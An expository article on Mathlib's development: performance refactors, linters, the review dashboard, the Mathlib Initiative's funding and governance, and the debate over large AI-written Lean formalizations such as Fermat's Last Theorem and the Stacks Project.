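A commutative monoid is a set with a zero and an addition whose result does not depend on the order or grouping of the terms. The natural numbers are one, and they also have an ordering that is compatible with addition. Mathlib used to combine the two in a single structure, the "ordered commutative monoid". It then also needed versions for groups, where one can subtract, for linear orders, where any two elements are comparable, and for groups with a linear order. With m kinds of algebra and n kinds of order, there can be up to m × n such structures. When Lean checked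 only whether something was a commutative monoid, it searched the ordered structures as well, and if the answer was no, it searched all of them before the check failed.

Yuyang Zhao separated the algebra from the order and added a third assumption that the two are compatible. This requires only about m + n structures, and Lean can stop as soon as one of the smaller searches fails. Users have to write three assumptions instead of one, but lookup time fell by 20% and Mathlib compiled 6% faster. Baanen made a similar change to the way Lean handles structure-preserving maps, which sped up lookup by 33% and cut the processor instructions needed to build Mathlib by 19%.

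Reviewers also had to explain the same points again and again, a problem that linters address. Mathlib defines 26 linters that check code as people write it. One reports hypotheses that a proof never uses, which sometimes shows that a theorem holds more generally than its author thought. A prototype linter warns about subtraction of natural numbers, because newcomers often forget that Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in that case.

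Another linter flags proofs that work today but will probably break later. Lean's `simp` command simplifies a statement using any applicable theorems that the library marks for this purpose. If the next step rewrites one specific expression, it may fail once someone adds a theorem that lets `simp` simplify further. The linter warns against this combination, so that adding a theorem in one file is less likely to break a proof in another.

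Every week a script also counts the known shortcuts in the code, such as the remaining porting notes. Baanen and colleagues worry that people will fix only what the script counts, so the community keeps a separate list of problems that are harder to measure, such as unwritten policies.

The speed-ups are the paper's best evidence because a server measures the build after every change. For the rest, the paper acknowledges that one "cannot measure its effects precisely" and cites Mathlib's continued growth as evidence that the automation is useful. This argument is weak because Mathlib might have kept growing anyway, and the number of open pull requests also grew, from about 1,000 in September 2024 to about 1,500 in August 2025.

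### The review dashboard

With so many open pull requests, even finding one to review is difficult. GitHub, which hosts Mathlib's code, can sort them by last update, but a passing comment counts as an update. In October 2022, Filippo Nuccio pointed out in the thread on the reorganization that a pull request people had worked on for two months could sit far back in the queue because its last update was only days old.

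In September 2024, Commelin's *queueboard* (2024) presented a prototype dashboard that he and Rothgang had been building for a few weeks, and that he was already using to choose what to review. The Lean community's *Mathlib4 review and triage dashboard* credits him with the initial design, architecture and infrastructure, and Rothgang with improving the design, adding more views and working out how long each pull request has waited for review. The program calculates this by adding up the periods in a pull request's history when it was ready for review, leaving out those when the author was making changes.

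Rothgang did much of the later development in public, often within weeks of a request. For instance, Mario Carneiro suggested a page showing authors why their pull request is not on the queue, and Rothgang had it running less than a month later. Another page is for "maintainers with little time".

The dashboard has since helped assign reviewers. A program picks someone at random from those who know the subject best, taking into account how much work each can accept. Rothgang reports that this keeps everyone from assuming that somebody else will do the review, and that it shows which subjects have too few reviewers. But some assigned pull requests still go stale, and a person has to follow them up. In a survey by Baanen and colleagues, many maintainers said the dashboard had become part of their normal routine. Baanen and colleagues did not report whether it had shortened waiting times.

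### The Lean FRO

Commelin was at the Lean FRO for a time, and people often still place him there. Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the organization in July 2023 as a nonprofit under Convergent Research, according to its *About* page. The Lean FRO develops Lean itself, including the compiler, the editor tools and the commands that find proofs automatically.

Lean and Mathlib depend closely on each other, and the Lean FRO's review of its first year described problems with Mathlib's speed and a backlog of technical debt. The FRO's roadmap for August 2024 to July 2025 therefore assigned employees to support the Mathlib maintainers, prepare the library for growth to 10 million lines, and improve the pull request process. Commelin's work on porting notes and the dashboard fits this plan.

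In July 2025 the Lean community's *Admin team* page called Commelin "a senior mathematical research engineer at the Lean FRO". *Growing Mathlib* listed him under both the FRO and Utrecht that August. Breitner (2025), in the 2 October slides *Report from the FRO*, included him in the FRO team and also named him as a leader of the Mathlib Initiative, so the two jobs may have overlapped. None of these sources gives the dates he joined or left the FRO. By February 2026 his homepage gave his job as director of the Initiative, although it still listed an FRO e-mail address. The Lean community's list of maintainers from June 2026 gives only the Initiative and Utrecht as his affiliations.

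### The Mathlib Initiative

The Initiative began with a $10 million gift from Alex Gerko, the founder and chief executive of the trading firm XTX Markets. The Lean FRO and Mathlib announced the gift on 24 July 2025. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* states that half is for the FRO and half for Mathlib, and that a new Mathlib Initiative will be "incubated at Renaissance Philanthropy". The Initiative launched that September under Commelin, Adam Topaz and Oliver Nash.

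The Mathlib Initiative's first-year roadmap, for October 2025 to September 2026, calls the review queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth. About 300 of the 1,500 open pull requests were waiting for review at the time, and the median wait was about two weeks. The rest were held up for other reasons, such as needing changes from their authors or depending on another pull request. The Initiative planned to pay a team of research mathematicians to sort the queue, do initial reviews and send each proposal to the right expert. It aimed to give contributors a response within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026.

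A round starts when someone submits a pull request, or marks it as ready again after making changes, and ends at the next response from a reviewer. The target measures how quickly reviewers respond, so a pull request can meet it in every round and still take months. Even if the target is met overall, a pull request that needs four rounds has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of at least one taking more than a week, assuming delays are independent. Meeting the target would still be a large improvement on a median of two weeks.

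There appear to be no published figures on whether the Initiative met the target, and no roadmap for a second year. In its first roadmap, the Initiative promised quarterly reports on response times and queue size. Commelin (2026) reviewed the first months in a January talk, *The Mathlib Initiative*, but the abstract mentions only new tools and editorial support and gives no numbers.

The roadmap also addressed projects built on top of Mathlib. If one project uses the March version of Mathlib and another uses the May version, a third may be unable to use both projects because the two versions may conflict. The Initiative planned common standards and tools to help such projects update together. It also wanted to organize the documentation and make it easier to extract AI training data from the library.

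Since July 2026, the two organizations have been jointly incubating Tau Ceti, a separate library in which AI systems write all the mathematics and humans set the direction. According to the Lean FRO's current roadmap, AI reviewers check every pull request before it can be merged.

### Who decides

When the Initiative was starting up, Commelin said that Mathlib's maintainer team "retains decision power and will remain in charge of the Mathlib library". Chris Hughes quoted this on 3 September 2025 in the chat thread *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (Massot 2025) and said he was a bit concerned. He thought most people who heard of the Initiative would assume it ran the library, because it would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name.

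Hughes was not quite right about the legal form. Nash had explained earlier in the thread that the Initiative is legally a program of Renaissance Philanthropy, though it could later become an independent nonprofit. But Hughes's worry is about what outsiders will assume, and the legal form hardly affects that. The announcement of the gift had already made Mathlib and the Initiative harder to tell apart, since its headline named Mathlib as the recipient. On the first day of the thread, one participant also mistook job openings at the Lean FRO for jobs at the Initiative, and Patrick Massot conceded that the situation was "a bit confusing".

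The published rules support Commelin, since they let the maintainers choose new maintainers themselves and give the Initiative no vote. In practice, though, the two groups overlap. Five of the 28 maintainers on the June 2026 list worked for the Initiative, including all three of its leaders. Most maintainers have teaching, supervision or administrative duties, whereas the Initiative's staff can review during working hours, so its staff will probably have more influence on what enters Mathlib than their number suggests.

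Nobody replied to Hughes in the thread. The next message came in November, when Nash invited the community to post requests on a public task list and promised that the Initiative would consider them all.

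## Published views on formal proof and AI

AI systems can now write Lean code much faster than Mathlib's reviewers can read it, which raises the question of what the code is for. Commelin and six colleagues published an answer in October 2026, building on ideas about formal proof that he presented in 2022, before AI systems could write much Lean.

Commelin sees formal proof as more than a way to check mathematics. In *What is Formalization of Mathematics?*, slides for a summer school in Utrecht, Commelin (2025) wrote that formalized mathematics can be "mechanically verified and manipulated". People can manipulate it by generalizing and reorganizing it, provided the code is good enough.

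### Proofs too large for one person

A few months after the Liquid Tensor Experiment ended, Commelin (2022) pointed out in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* that most mathematical projects have at most three authors. Formalization projects grow much larger. About 15 people formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory, about 20 formalized the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing balls, and about 15 worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Commelin attributes this to the proof checker, which ensures that the parts fit together, so contributors can pick a part that suits them without understanding the whole.

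Scholze had said that he could not keep all the objects in his proof in his "RAM". Commelin argued that Lean handles the bookkeeping in such a proof, so people can concentrate on one lemma and then return to the big picture. He did not argue that Lean makes the proof easier.

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, call unnecessary difficulty "accidental complexity". For example, an author may cite the proof of a lemma instead of the lemma, because the proof shows slightly more than the lemma states. Or an author may ask readers to reread a section of someone else's paper with one assumption changed. Neither works in Lean, because once Lean has checked a proof, later work can use only the statement that was proved. Anything else it needs must have its own statement.

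The rest is "inherent complexity", which comes from how much a reader has to know to follow the argument. Commelin and Topaz divide it up with abstraction boundaries, which separate how an object behaves from how it is built. The group axioms are a familiar example. A theorem proved from them applies to groups of permutations and groups of matrices alike, and mathematicians can use it without knowing what the group's elements are.

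### A specification for Ext

In what Commelin and Topaz call spec-driven development, a team first writes down the object it wants and the properties the object should have, leaving the construction and proofs blank. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` marks these blanks and can temporarily replace any definition or proof. Somebody must eventually fill in each `sorry`, but meanwhile everyone else can use the object as if it were finished.

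One of their examples is Ext, which the team needed just to state Scholze's theorem. The initial target was an abelian group Extⁿ(X, Y) for all objects X and Y and every natural number n. The specification then had two main parts. One is that Ext⁰(X, Y) is the group of maps from X to Y. The other concerns any X₁ that sits inside X₂ with quotient X₃, and requires an exact sequence

… → Extⁿ(X₃, Y) → Extⁿ(X₂, Y) → Extⁿ(X₁, Y) → Extⁿ⁺¹(X₃, Y) → …

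where the kernel of each map is the image of the one before.

These properties are already enough for calculations. Suppose X₁, X₂ and Y are all the integers ℤ, and X₁ maps into X₂ by multiplication by 2, so X₃ is ℤ/2. Every map from ℤ to ℤ is multiplication by some integer, so Ext⁰(ℤ, ℤ) is ℤ. Part of the sequence then reads

ℤ → ℤ → Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ) → Ext¹(ℤ, ℤ),

where the first map is multiplication by 2. The last group is zero because ℤ is a free group, so Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ) is ℤ/2. Nobody needs to know how Ext was constructed to follow this.

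Both parts of the specification are necessary. The sequence would still be exact if every Ext group were zero, and only the condition on Ext⁰ rules out that case.

The Lean code printed in the paper gets the sequence wrong. Its connecting map goes from Extⁿ(X₁, Y) to Extⁿ⁺¹(X₁, Y) instead of Extⁿ⁺¹(X₃, Y). In the example above, that would make every integer even. The error does not affect the Liquid Tensor Experiment, where the team proved the correct properties, but it illustrates a limit of the method. Lean accepts a false statement if `sorry` stands in for its proof. Trying to fill in the proof has to expose the mistake, but until then others can build on the false statement.

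Specifications also help when a definition has to change. Partway through the project, the team needed Ext groups of complexes as well as of single objects. Proofs that used only the listed properties should still work after such a change, and Lean reports the ones that break. Commelin adds in his slides that changing a specification takes much less work than changing a whole library, and that some of the team's larger revisions were painful.

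### Trusting code that no person wrote

The main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment depends on several thousand definitions, including those in Mathlib, so few people will read them all. Commelin and Topaz describe the project's examples folder as a "duck test" that readers can use instead, after the saying that something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck.

This is strong evidence but not proof. They thought innocent mistakes in definitions were rare, because an honest human author works from a mental picture of the objects.

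Their paper mentions AI only briefly. They thought that machine learning might use records of how projects develop, and hoped that AI would help reduce the effort of using proof assistants "in the near future". AI has done so, but the assumption of honest human authors no longer holds for much new Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that such code is still an important signal, but that readers should first run some tests if an AI system wrote it. In many cases nobody has run such tests systematically.

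Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three things to check: that the proofs compile, that they don't rely on extra axioms, and that the formal statements mean what people say they mean. Programs can do the first two checks, but the third needs something like the duck test, which judges a thing by whether it behaves as expected. Palomar is a public registry of Lean-verified results, incubated by the Lean FRO and a partner organization, that is meant to make these checks easier for readers who are not Lean experts.

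### The October 2026 post

The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics emerged from a September 2025 workshop in Leiden that Commelin helped organize, though that alone does not make him an author of it. His fullest statement on AI came a year later, in a joint post on Buzzard's Xena blog.

Commelin wrote *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) with Avigad, Buzzard, Rémy Degenne, Kim Morrison, Oliver Nash and Adam Topaz in response to an OpenAI release that, according to Xena, contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. They state that they do not speak for any organization.

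Others had already called for a rapid effort to formalize everything. Shafto, in *The Infinity Project*, proposed spending $112.5 million to do it within five years. Asher, in *Formalize everything, now!* (September 2026), endorsed a plan by Jared Duker Lichtman, who estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean.

Avigad and colleagues want almost all definitions, theorems and proofs to have a formal version, and they expect AI to do much of the work. But they object to formalizing mathematics as quickly as possible. They argue that a formalization has little value if nobody uses it, and that a "lousy" formalization of existing results is worse than none.

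They begin with sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls as densely as possible. A team was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's solution in eight dimensions when, in February 2026, the AI company Math, Inc. "tried to hijack" the project, as the post puts it. The team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and started again, "still with ample help from AI".

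Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard praised the result but is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof, and the seven authors think Claude's code probably has little lasting value. Asher, who is much keener on speed, largely agrees about the code. He notes that the code proves background results only in the special cases it needs, and that Anthropic considers it too long and unsuitable for Mathlib. It is about five times as long as Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile.

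Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so a formal proof had to offer something beyond correctness. Formalization played a different role for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced solutions that blow up in finite time, with a Lean formalization. Avigad and colleagues write that the ordinary proof is mostly incomprehensible, but that there is little doubt about the result because Lean checked it. They still call the formal proof a "mixed blessing". Mathematicians were angry about how OpenAI had obtained the result and credited ideas, and worried that a focus on correctness discourages understanding.

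The post praises OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Anthropic's work on the density of zeros of the Riemann zeta function. According to the post, both results contributed to understanding, and mathematicians then built on them.

The unit distance result also illustrates why they want a better library. Its new argument is short but relies on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. According to Asher, a Lean version that assumed two of that theory's results ran to about 33,000 lines, while a complete one took 1.2 million. A good library would let people formalize that background once instead of every time they need it.

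These examples support the claim about waste better than the claim about damage. The authors fear that a failed effort could discourage good research, disrupt the norms that research depends on and set the field back decades. But in the sphere packing and Fermat cases, the people working on better formalizations carried on, and the post gives no example of a bad library that prevented a good one. The greater danger may be to funding and credit, since a sponsor may be reluctant to fund work on a theorem that a company has already announced as formalized.

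### What they propose

According to a summary by Alonso (2026), *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* estimates that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner. It asks people to contribute to Mathlib, draft roadmaps and provide resources for two AI projects, Tau Ceti and Formal Frontier. It also calls for a nonprofit platform, with mathematicians in control of the tools.

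Alonso lists ten values that they derive from Mathlib's own, including relying on libraries that people manage, generalizing theorems, avoiding duplication, reviewing additions in public and linking to the existing literature. They also consider it counterproductive to accept bad code and plan to fix it later. Alonso thinks the post's main strength is that it treats quality as a question of governance, meaning who reviews the code, by what standards and for what use.

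Formal Frontier, an open-source project that the Mathlib Initiative started in May 2026, uses AI agents to turn mathematical texts into Lean libraries. Alonso counts 41 libraries published so far. Results in a text that covers a whole subject are usually more general than a single theorem needs, so starting from such a text should avoid one weakness of the Fermat code. But 41 libraries could easily define the same concept in several incompatible ways, so the rule against duplication will be hard to follow.

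Commelin, Nash and Topaz speak only for themselves, but they are asking for resources for projects that their own organization, the Mathlib Initiative, runs or supports. This interest does not make their argument wrong, though it is relevant to a proposal about who should control the tools.

Commelin has also backed a project with far lower standards. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, credits him and Morrison with "merely true", a repository for AI-written Lean code that nobody reviews. Any identifiable contributor can add code if it passes the automatic tests. When a new version of Lean breaks a file, the plan is to delete the file and hope someone repairs it.

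These rules conflict with several of the ten values, including public review and compatibility with new versions. One can reconcile the two positions if merely true is mainly a source of training data and a way to keep unreviewed code out of Mathlib. The merely true README mentions training data first and suggests only that the code may "perhaps even" be a source for human mathematics.

### Is a library always the goal?

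Formally checking the proof of a new theorem can be valuable even if nobody reuses the code. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) cites Commelin's best-known project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, as a case where correctness was the goal. Avigad and colleagues allow for this in the Navier–Stokes case, but their opening claim that an unused formalization is not worth much is too broad.

Such checks now take little effort. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that he and his collaborators used AI to formalize the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations in about 48 hours. The code has 414,000 lines, more than four times as many as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which took 19 months. Formalizing a 145-page paper of his own took about 36 hours. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in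 Lean*, explain how mathematicians can check their results this way. They say the guide is not for people who want to write "beautiful, curated Lean code" for Mathlib.

There is some evidence that a shared library still helps, though it saves less work than it used to if an AI system can rebuild the background for a theorem in two days. In *AutoformBench*, Cabannes (2026) gave frontier models 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources. The models received each proof in ordinary language but had to build the missing definitions and lemmas themselves. Their success depended less on the area of mathematics than on how well they built these.

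A shared library is also useful however well models write code, because people have to check each definition only once. Every separate formalization has its own definitions, and someone has to check that they are right. If two groups define the same object differently, a third group cannot combine their theorems without first proving that the definitions agree.

Some expert formalizers object to using AI on this scale at all. Avigad and colleagues say some of their closest friends and colleagues are strongly opposed, but do not name them or give their reasons. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer who worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, does not call for AI to be kept out, but his argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) could support such a view. He argues that formalizing by hand means first thinking about how to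 write the definitions and proofs, and that this thinking produces understanding. He sees very little connection between that and AI.

The post is partly consistent with Nuccio's argument, since it describes improving concepts as part of the joy of formalizing by hand. Commelin's experience also fits the argument, because he could follow Scholze's proof only by working through it in Lean. An AI-written library could meet all ten values even if nobody learned anything by writing it. People would then have to gain understanding by using the library, or by planning it, as they do for Tau Ceti.

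### The Stacks Project in Lean

On 4 November, less than three weeks after the post, the AI company Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of algebraic geometry. The Lean version has about 16 million lines, more than six times as many as Mathlib.

Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* argues that formal verification is becoming essential because AI systems produce proofs faster than people can check them. In algebraic geometry, even a short new proof may rely on a long chain of earlier theorems, and Lean lacked many of them. Avigad and colleagues want a comprehensive library for much the same reason. Axiom also says it designed the code for reuse, with clean abstractions and stable interfaces.

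The Stacks Project gives each result a permanent four-character tag, and Axiom links every Lean declaration to the corresponding tag. This should help readers judge the definitions, because a geometer can compare a formal definition with the text it came from without guessing which version of a concept the code uses.

The size of the library is more worrying. It has roughly 2,100 lines of Lean for each page of the original, while Commelin and Lewis needed about 500 lines per page for the core of their work on Witt vectors. The texts are too different for a precise comparison, but anyone improving or reorganizing the library will have a lot of code to work through. Axiom calls it the largest reusable library of formalized mathematics ever built. Whether it is reusable in practice will depend on how many outside projects import it and can keep it working as Lean and Mathlib change.
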